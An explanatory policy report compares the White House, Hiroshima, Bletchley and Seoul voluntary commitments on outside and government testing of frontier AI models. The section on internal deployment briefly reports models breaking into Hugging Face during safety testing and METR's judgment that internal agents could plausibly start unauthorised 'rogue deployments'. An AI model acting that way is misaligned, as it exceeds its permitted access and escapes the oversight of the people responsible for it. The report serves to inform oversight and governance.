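# Outside Testing and Government Access in Voluntary AI Commitments

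## What were the four sets of commitments, and what counts as outside testing?

Outside testing of an AI model means testing by people who do not work for the company that built it. They can be specialists the company hires, researchers at a separate organisation, or government staff. Governments brokered four voluntary texts that dealt with such testing, among many other things. The White House secured pledges from leading AI companies in July 2023. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct that October, and three days later the UK issued a statement on safety testing at its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK and South Korea announced further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

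None of the four is law, and they are different kinds of document. This matters to anyone who wants to hold a company to its word, because the minutes of a meeting it attended hardly commit it in the way a pledge does.

| Text | Date | Who issued it | Who joined or took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023, with later additions | US White House | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability. July 2024: Apple |
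| Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders | No signatories in the text |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | UK, as chair of the summit | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US; Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024, with later additions | UK and South Korea | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

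### Four kinds of document

The White House commitments are promises by companies. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the first seven companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" and make seven further pledges on matters such as cybersecurity, watermarking and public reporting. They intended the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration had already consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, according to the official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when officials called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from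 Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those eight agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Apple was the last company to join, which the White House announced in July 2024.

The Hiroshima code has no comparable list of signatories. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, trace it to the G7's May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, where the member governments started a joint process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, which the governments describe as "voluntary guidance" for organisations building the most advanced systems. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. When the G7 leaders (2023) released the code, they called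 on developers "to commit to the application" of it, so developers had yet to commit. In *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on guiding principles*, the European Commission said it expected the first signatories "in the near future".

The closest thing to a membership list is the set of organisations that have since filed reports. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a scheme under which any developer can describe how its practices line up with the code. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 to do so, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November 2025, nine of them Japanese. The OECD launched a revised version of the scheme in June 2026. Filing a report is also voluntary, and an organisation that files one is describing its conduct,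 which is weaker than promising it.

The Bletchley testing statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), is the chair's record of a meeting on the second day of the summit. Ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies took part, without China. The statement reports what the participants "recognised" and "acknowledged", and what the governments among them "plan" to do. People often confuse it with the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI that every country at the summit, including China, endorsed on the first day. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), called the testing statement "a landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, and the press wrote of "signatories", as in Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*. These descriptions overstate its status, since the published text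 has no signatures. It is the only one of the four texts that includes both governments and companies as participants, so it is the main source for what governments themselves took on.

The Seoul commitments were again made by companies, but this time they included a promise to publish a specific kind of document. The 16 companies agreed to follow eight paragraphs of pledges and to show how they had done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks", as quoted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework publicly explains which dangers a company checks for, when it would judge a risk intolerable, and what it would do then. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025. An outsider can at least check whether a company published a framework by then, which is more than the other three texts allow on most points.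 The companies also came from a wider range of regions. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlights Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

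Seven companies, or their subsidiaries, appear on all three lists of names: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies have made fewer of these voluntary commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI took part at Bletchley and joined at Seoul but never made the White House pledges. The software company Adobe made those pledges but was neither in the Bletchley session nor among the first 16 companies at Seoul.

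A company that ignores any of these texts breaks no law, but in the United States there may be an indirect way to enforce them. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, published by the law firm Kelley Drye soon after the first White House event, describes how. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break promises to the public, and it has used that power against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. The law firm conceded that many of the pledges were vague, but thought the one on internal and external testing was specific enough to act on at once. On this theory the offence is misleading consumers, so companies have no duty to test, and one that openly withdrew its pledge would presumably be much harder to act against.

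The governments presented the texts as stopgaps. The White House called its list "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". At Bletchley, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*).

### Frontier models, evaluation and red-teaming

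The texts mainly cover the most capable models of the day, known as frontier models. The Seoul companies defined these as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under this definition, a model can lose its frontier status within a year as more capable models appear.

Small differences in the definition of a frontier model decide which models a promise covers. In July 2023 the companies limited their model-specific White House pledges to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", citing GPT-4 and Claude 2 among their examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excludes every model then on the market, and perhaps also later models that only matched the leader. The September text instead uses the most advanced model the company itself had produced as the point of comparison.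 The Seoul phrase "match or exceed" includes models that equal the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes any model no more than a year behind the best. Below, "frontier model" means one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

Evaluation is the broad term for testing such a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the empirical assessment of AI systems "to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks". Evaluations include fixed sets of exam questions and studies of how people use the model. Red-teaming is the adversarial kind, in which the tester tries to make the model do something harmful or unintended, for instance by wording a forbidden request so that the model fails to refuse it. The White House and Hiroshima texts treat red-teaming as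 one form of evaluation among others.

One worry is that a model could help an untrained person carry out dangerous biological work. Exam questions can show what the model knows about the subject, and red-teaming can show whether someone can get past its refusals, but neither shows whether a beginner in a real laboratory gets further with the model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together stand in for the process of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the ordinary internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

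Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it finished the core sequence. On one component, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Its results also don't establish the effect of the much stronger models released since then.

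The trial also shows what a serious test can require. The researchers needed an equipped laboratory, two months, and models running without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. With the filters on, a poor result might have reflected the filters rather than the model's usefulness. An outsider who can only send prompts to the public version of a model cannot easily run such a test.

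### Paid experts, independent evaluators and governments

An "outside" tester can be anyone who isn't an employee of the company, including an expert the company pays, such as a virologist hired for two weeks to probe a new model. She may be excellent at it, but the company chose her, pays her and decides what she sees, and her contract may govern what she can publish.

In this report, an evaluator is independent if its selection, pay and right to publish do not depend on the developer's approval. Adan and colleagues mainly require that evaluators be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them "without undue influence" from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and keep operating over time. A group that is completely free to publish does not fully meet these conditions if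 it relies on computing credits that the provider can withdraw.

By this standard, a good deal of what companies call external testing is not independent. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators typically get access when a frontier company either chooses to let them in or commissions and pays them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. The White House's 2023 fact sheets called the outsiders "independent experts" but attached no such conditions, so the phrase could include the virologist on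 a two-week contract.

Government testers are paid from public funds and can bring in knowledge that private testers lack. The UK said that its new testing institute would "draw on the specialist expertise of the defence and national security community", as Information Age reported. Under a voluntary arrangement, however, government testers still need the company to give them access. A government can also take part in a test without controlling it. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks and translated test data, but Singapore and the UK led the work, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

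### The "own homework" argument

Sunak made the best-known case for bringing in outsiders. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," he said of AI companies at the close of the Bletchley summit, as quoted in the UK government's press release of 2 November 2023. He had given his reasons a week earlier at the Royal Society, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had an incentive to build the best models fastest. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that only states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe.

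Of these reasons, only national security and legitimacy favour government testers in particular. If the problem is a company's incentives or the limits of its own understanding, any competent outsider would help, and an independent research group might do as well as a ministry. Sunak combined the two kinds of argument because he was announcing a government institute. He also made clear that the institute was an alternative to early legislation: "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." The government therefore relied on companies' consent for access to the models it did not want them to check alone.

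Brundage and colleagues think it would not be enough for companies to publish more and let the public judge. Many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise, so somebody outside the company has to see private material and report on it credibly. They compare this to financial auditing, where outsiders routinely examine a company's private accounts. They are also wary of leaving the whole job to governments, which may lack technical staff and move too slowly.

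Sunak's claim that only developers had been testing was probably slightly oversimplified, though there is little evidence on company practice in mid-2023. Kelley Drye noted in July 2023 that some of the White House pledges reflected practices already common among the seven companies, but did not specify which. In the Royal Society speech, Sunak also said that AI companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". This did not contradict his claim, since having access to a model is different from testing it. But it does mean that at least one government had access by the time of the Bletchley summit, on terms that the companies had agreed to and could presumably revise.

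## Who was meant to do the testing?

All four texts call for some testing by people outside the company. They are much less clear about who those people should be, and in most cases the company chooses them.

### Experts of the company's choosing

In July 2023 the first seven companies promised the White House "internal and external red-teaming". Under that heading they committed to develop "a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", which would include "drawing on independent domain experts". Under this pledge, the company designs the regime, finds the experts and decides what to ask them. The experts know a subject such as virology or computer security, but they need not belong to an organisation whose business is checking AI companies.

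"Drawing on" outside experts can mean having a virologist spend two weeks attacking a model, or an afternoon suggesting questions for the company's own staff to try. The promise of external red-teaming requires outsiders to do some of the attacking, but the companies did not say how much. The White House fact sheet, as reproduced by AGORA, described the testing as "carried out in part by independent experts", a description that even a small share of the work would meet.

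The pledge names no government tester, although a government brokered it. It mentions governments only in the second commitment, on sharing information, where the companies agree to "engage closely with governments" and others "as appropriate". The fourth commitment allows for testing by people the companies have not picked. The companies promise bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find and responsibly report weaknesses, reasoning that some will remain "even after robust red-teaming". This is useful, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for testing.

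The version that eight more companies signed in September 2023 kept the wording on experts and added two qualifiers. The White House text described red-teaming as essential "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies were also to consider the listed dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualifier makes sense for a company like Adobe, whose image software is unlikely to help anyone make pathogens. But each company judges for itself which dangers are relevant, and so which kinds of expert it needs.

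On the day the commitments were announced, O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight but "don't detail who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies also had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether senior staff had to see the results before making it. A company could therefore hire outside experts and keep its promise even if no one in charge read their findings.

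In the Hiroshima code that October, the G7 governments asked developers to employ "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". The code applies "independent" to the testing, whereas the White House text applies it to the experts. The G7 wording is arguably stronger, because an independent expert can still be given a test that the company designed. But the G7 did not define independence, and "diverse" could refer to the methods, the testers or both. The request is also subject to a general qualifier that organisations should act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks".

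The code doesn't name a state tester either, which is more surprising in a document that governments wrote themselves. It says developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities with public authorities, again "as appropriate". The governments left themselves room to go further at home, noting that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions. Three days later, at Bletchley Park, all seven governments and four other participants accepted a role in outside testing.

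### Was "state-led testing" agreed at Bletchley?

The UK's documents differ on how large a role governments accepted. In the Bletchley testing statement, governments recognise "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries. The passive "are undertaken" leaves open who carries out the evaluations. A government could fill this role without testing models itself, just as the British state makes sure that older cars pass an annual safety test but leaves most of the testing to private garages. Developers, meanwhile, have a "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" of their own.

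The UK government also published a general account of the two days, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It opens with a much bolder claim, that a number of countries and the companies "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. In this version, governments run or at least direct the tests. Some of the press read it that way. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that models from leading companies "will be examined by government officials".

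Some evidence supports the bold version. In the testing statement, governments and developers recognise the importance of collaborating on testing, and governments "plan" to invest in "public sector capability for testing". The statement also records that the UK had launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) to build the capacity to conduct tests. In his closing speech, Sunak said that governments and companies would "work together on testing" new models before release. In the chair's summary, the UK welcomes promises made by companies at the summit to cooperate with the institute on "pre-deployment testing". So testing by the British state was plainly under discussion, and some companies had agreed to it in some form.

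The bold version is hard to find elsewhere, even in the body of the same summary. There the countries commit, "depending on their circumstances", to developing "appropriate state-led evaluation and safety research". The companies agree to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Here "state-led" describes the evaluation and research that countries will develop, while the testing that companies accept only has to be independent, so a private evaluator could do it. The summary also refers readers to the testing statement for the plan. A week later Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, gave Parliament the milder wording almost word for word. The minister reported a joint agreement that frontier models would "be tested for safety" before and after release, and did not say that anyone had agreed to state-led testing.

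The other governments' remarks on the day also suggest that they had agreed to less. In a comment the UK government published with its press release, Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, endorsed the principle that governments "should develop capabilities to test the safety of frontier AI systems". The German government wrote that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute and looked forward to exploring cooperation, which would be odd if it had agreed that day to lead the testing of frontier models.

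A joint statement issued six months later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, supports the same conclusion. It came from ministers of 27 countries and the European Union, including every government from the Bletchley testing session. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognises "our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. Promoting evaluations is a smaller task than ensuring they happen, and much smaller than leading them. The larger group may have diluted the language, but if an agreement on state-led testing had already existed, the statement would probably have at least partly reflected it.

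The weaker reading is therefore the better one. The governments at Bletchley accepted that outsiders should test frontier models and that governments were partly responsible for ensuring this happened. Some of them, the UK above all, intended to do the testing themselves. "State-led testing" fairly describes what the British government wanted, and as host it had an obvious reason to announce as much as it could. The difference matters if a company turns a government tester away, because the company has broken an agreement under the stronger reading, but under the testing statement it can answer that a private evaluator has already examined the model.

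### "As appropriate" and "if at all"

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 repeated the White House pledge in a narrower form. They affirmed "internal and external red-teaming" of their frontier models for "severe and novel threats", and listed it among "current best practices". The White House pledge also covered societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The Seoul commitments mention societal risks separately, as a subject for research. They also omit the reference to independent domain experts, so they set no qualifications for outside red-teamers and don't specify how independent those red-teamers must be.

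The new material is in the numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, each company's risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The companies give "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate" as examples of outside sources. A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Neither the White House pledges nor the Hiroshima code had mentioned a government as a possible source of test results.

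But this paragraph only requires the company to consider outside results that already exist, where it thinks that appropriate. The company does not have to arrange any tests, so if no government has tested the model and the company has hired no independent evaluator, it has nothing to consider. The paragraph has more force once a test has taken place. A company whose home government had found that its model gave real help with a chemical weapon would struggle to explain why it was not appropriate to consider that result.

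Paragraph VIII is weaker still. In it, the companies agree to explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders such as governments, academics and the public in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety framework is adequate, and checking whether they follow it. The words "if at all" make this a promise only to disclose, so a company could keep it by stating that it involves no outsiders in any of these activities.

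On the first point, a truthful "nobody" would amount to admitting that the company had not done the external red-teaming it also affirmed. The company could give that answer on the other two points without contradicting its commitments, because they don't include a promise that an outsider will judge whether its safety framework is good enough or whether the company is following it. Paragraph VI covers keeping to the commitments, but through "internal accountability and governance frameworks".

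Paragraph VIII commits companies to reporting any involvement of external actors, but not to involving them. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute overstates this by saying that external actors "should be engaged" in assessing risk, in the company's safety plans and in their implementation. The reporting commitment still has some use, because honest answers give the public a way to compare companies, and few companies would want to report that they involve nobody.

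### Running, commissioning, informing and advising

Part of the confusion over these clauses comes from treating four jobs as one, though different people can do them. Suppose a company worries that a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Somebody has to run a test by giving the model tasks and scoring its responses. Somebody has to commission the test, which means deciding that it is needed, picking the tester and usually paying. Somebody may supply results for the company's own risk assessment, as a health ministry might if it had tested the model for its own reasons. Somebody may also advise on how much help with making a virus would be too much to accept (the threshold), which doesn't require using the model.

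| Job | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Company staff and outside experts | Developers and unnamed outsiders | Developers and unnamed outsiders; the UK plans to test through its institute | Company staff and unnamed outsiders |
| Commissioning a test | The company | The developer, by implication | Unstated, but governments are to see that it happens | The company, by implication |
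| Supplying results for the company's risk assessment | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Independent evaluators, home governments and bodies those governments approve, "as appropriate" |
| Advising on risk thresholds | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | "Trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate" |

The threshold entry comes from paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, where the companies say they should define their limits "with input from trusted actors". A government that gives such input advises a company on its policy but does not test anything. Counting that advice as outside testing would make the commitments look stronger than they are.

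All four texts should pay more attention to who commissions a test, because the commissioner decides which question it answers. UK AISI lists freedom in "choosing which risks to evaluate for" as part of what makes an evaluator legitimate. An outside expert with complete freedom over her methods may still be testing for a danger that the company already knows is small.

Running a test involves several tasks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, break an audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and they argue that different bodies can take different steps. Dividing the steps this way is hard. According to Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a person may need to know much about how a test was built to interpret its results, so whoever developed the test keeps some influence over what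 it seems to show.

None of the four texts gives an outsider the power to decide what happens to the model, even where a government does the testing. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, told its members that UK AISI was not a regulator, that the institute saw its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, and that developers would still decide whether to release their models.

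### Should companies choose their own testers?

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the choice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the White House announcement, sets it out at length in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum argues that few organisations can assess a frontier model rigorously and securely. These organisations design their studies differently, and without shared technical standards their results are hard to compare. The Forum also argues that a company's own staff know its model best, so they are well placed to judge when an outside assessment would be most informative. If a model falls just short of a danger threshold, it may be worth having outsiders repeat the tests for that danger. If it is far below the threshold, a lighter check of the company's work may be enough.

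*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment and skill to do this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. It changed the retraining process in response to their comments. A rule that outsiders must run every important test themselves might have produced a worse test here. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and the assessors were commenting on an experiment that the company had designed and run.

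The scarcity argument doesn't show that companies should choose their own testers. If only a handful of organisations can do the work, somebody has to choose among them carefully, but a government could do that. The argument from inside knowledge is better, but staff who know where a test would be most informative also know where it would be most awkward for the company, and could steer testers away from it.

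Thurnherr and colleagues accept that much of the expertise is in the private sector. But they point out that hiring an outsider does not fully solve the problem of companies assessing themselves, because an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to please its client. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results, which rules out the most direct pressure, but an evaluator can still hope to be hired again.

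How much this matters probably depends on the danger. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies tend to be more involved where the potential harm to others is severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and checking a company's claims is expensive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. For AI, Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in the safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They would leave simpler tests, which only require sending prompts, largely to private evaluators under public oversight. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study describes how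 other industries divide the work and did not measure whether the division makes anyone safer.

Still, this reasoning bears directly on these pledges. The dangers near the top of the companies' lists, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, could cause severe harm, and the relevant information is often secret. On this reasoning, a company's free choice of tester is hardest to defend for those dangers. The Frontier Model Forum concedes part of the point, noting that outside assessment can be especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when it founded the institute, argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", because developers' own safety research followed "no common standard in quality or consistency".

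Other arrangements fall in between. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of private auditors, with firms appointed to audits according to their expertise. They would fund outside auditors partly through fees on the industry. If a public body made the appointments, companies would help pay for the testing without choosing the testers. No company agreed to anything like that in the White House or Seoul commitments.

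## At what point in a model's life was testing promised?

If an outside tester finds a dangerous ability a month before release, the company has time to fix the model or hold it back, but after release it can only limit the damage. All four texts call for testing around the time of a model's release. They differ on what should happen earlier and later, and none sets a length for the tests.

In July 2023 the companies promised the White House a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They clearly had testing before release in mind, although "for" doesn't strictly mean "before". The administration wrote in its introduction that companies must make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and the companies agreed to publish tests of each model's "fitness for deployment". For the period after release, they offered outsiders only the bounties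 and prizes for reporting weaknesses.

The G7 governments asked for more in the Hiroshima code. They wanted testing to take place "at several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", in particular before deployment. They also wanted developers to monitor for misuse and new weaknesses after deployment, "as and when appropriate". However, they did not specify which checkpoints should involve outsiders, so a developer could use its own staff for all but one of them.

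The Bletchley testing statement has the clearest wording on outside testing after release. The UK government's text states that external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

The Seoul companies' commitments start earliest in a model's life. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies promised to assess risks "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". But assessing a risk is a looser task than testing a model, and before training there is no model to test. The clause on outside evaluations sets no separate timing, so a company could rely entirely on its own staff until late in development.

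Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, describes what the training clause could mean in practice. Before a large training run, a company could disclose the expected dates, the computing power, and how capable it expects the model to be. It could also disclose which outside bodies it has hired to test the model and "how many weeks and months" they will have. Testers could then plan ahead, and anyone could later compare the plan with what happened. Belfield thinks the burden would be small, since companies already hold this information. The harder problem is that rivals could use it to infer release dates, so Belfield suggests sharing the most sensitive details only with trusted parties such as home governments.

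### How scope decides timing

The promises to test before release don't cover every model. The July 2023 pledge covers only models that are more powerful than the industry's best, and the White House text of September 2023 covers only models that are more powerful than the company's own best.

Suppose there were an agreed score for overall power, and the industry's best model scored 80. A second-tier developer, whose best model so far scores 60, releases a new flagship that scores 70. Later it releases a cheaper version that scores 65 and a small update of the flagship that scores 71. The table applies each scope literally to these releases and two others.

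| Release | July 2023 scope | September 2023 scope | Seoul scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-tier flagship (70) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Cheaper version (65) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small update (71) | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Another company's model that equals the leader (80) | Not covered | Covered if it beats that company's own best | Covered |
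| New industry leader (85) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The small update is a borderline case because it is more powerful than the company's best model, but the company could deny that it is a "major" release or a "new" model. The wording presumably changed because most of the eight companies that joined in September were not building the industry's strongest models, so their pledge would have covered almost nothing under the July scope.

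Both White House scopes also depend on whether a model is "overall more powerful". A model that is weaker in general but unusually good at biology or hacking could fall outside both, even though the companies said they would look for dangers in those areas.

The leading companies have sometimes documented more than the literal scope requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September flagship, gained an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within weeks. A week later, OpenAI added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra. The agents were a new product built on an existing model, so neither White House scope would have required new testing. However, publishing an appendix doesn't show that outsiders tested what it covers.

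### Models used only inside the company

The White House pledge applies to public releases, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without having to test it. The other three texts refer to "deployment", which could include giving a model to the company's own staff, but none of them defines the word.

In 2023 it was easy to overlook the risks a model poses before its release. By 2026 companies were using models internally as agents that could act for long periods without a person guiding them. That July, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After the breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He argued that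 a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or internal tests. On this view, much of the danger has already begun by the time a model is tested just before launch.

During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI's staff had seen unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations missed. OpenAI drew a related conclusion, that testing before deployment "must be paired with close monitoring". This is a reason to test earlier, but also not to expect too much from any test, since some behaviour may only appear when people use the model for real work.

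Internal models can also be well ahead of public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. On average, the internal models were about five points ahead on a capability index. The comparison counts a model from when most employees could use it, so it leaves out any earlier use by smaller teams. It is hard to say how much extra danger five points represents. But in *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who warned that companies had often not put internal safeguards in place.

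OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by testing before internal use as well. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process", introduced for GPT-6 Astra, which required tests of the model's behaviour before staff could use it. Use was then restricted for a period before the model became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. This testing came earlier than any the White House pledge requires, but OpenAI was checking its own model.

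For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they were using internally. The assessment was not tied to any product launch. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this finding to become less reassuring within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Regular reviews like this can cover models that a promise tied to release does not, though they may come some time after staff have started using a model.

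In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that OpenAI was in talks with the research groups METR and Redwood Research but had named no partner. By November OpenAI had a pilot, which looked much more restrictive than its chief executive's original promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

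*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Lawmakers would set a minimum wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, before a company could use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would begin when the company filed a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, with an auditor. The auditor could then check that the version in use is the one that was tested. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early. The company could keep training the model during the wait, partly because a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing.

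### Early versions, updates and open weights

At present there is often no such match. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and outsiders who test before release often work on one of these rather than on the finished product. (In the Hiroshima code, "checkpoints" are stages at which to test.) The American and British government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 warned that an updated version "may yield different findings" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

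Giving testers more time can widen the gap between the model they test and the one released. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may change a great deal in the last 20 business days before release, so the version testers receive at the start may be too different from the one the public gets. Developers can address this by supplying several checkpoints and leaving time for a final check. OpenAI did part of this with GPT-4o in 2024, when it gave red-teamers successive versions from early March until late June, after the May launch.

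Earlier testing can lose its value if no one checks the final version. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teamers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. That is slightly overstated if outsiders did confirm the fix, but OpenAI ran that exercise and reported its result. The company broke no promise here, because none of the four texts requires the tested version to be the released one.

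Models also keep changing after launch. In the Astra system card, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions and differ from those published at launch. An outside evaluation can therefore go out of date while the product keeps the same name. Companies that made only the White House pledge did not commit to new red-teaming in that case, because the pledge covers new models. The Hiroshima and Bletchley wording is better here because both texts call for testing to continue after deployment.

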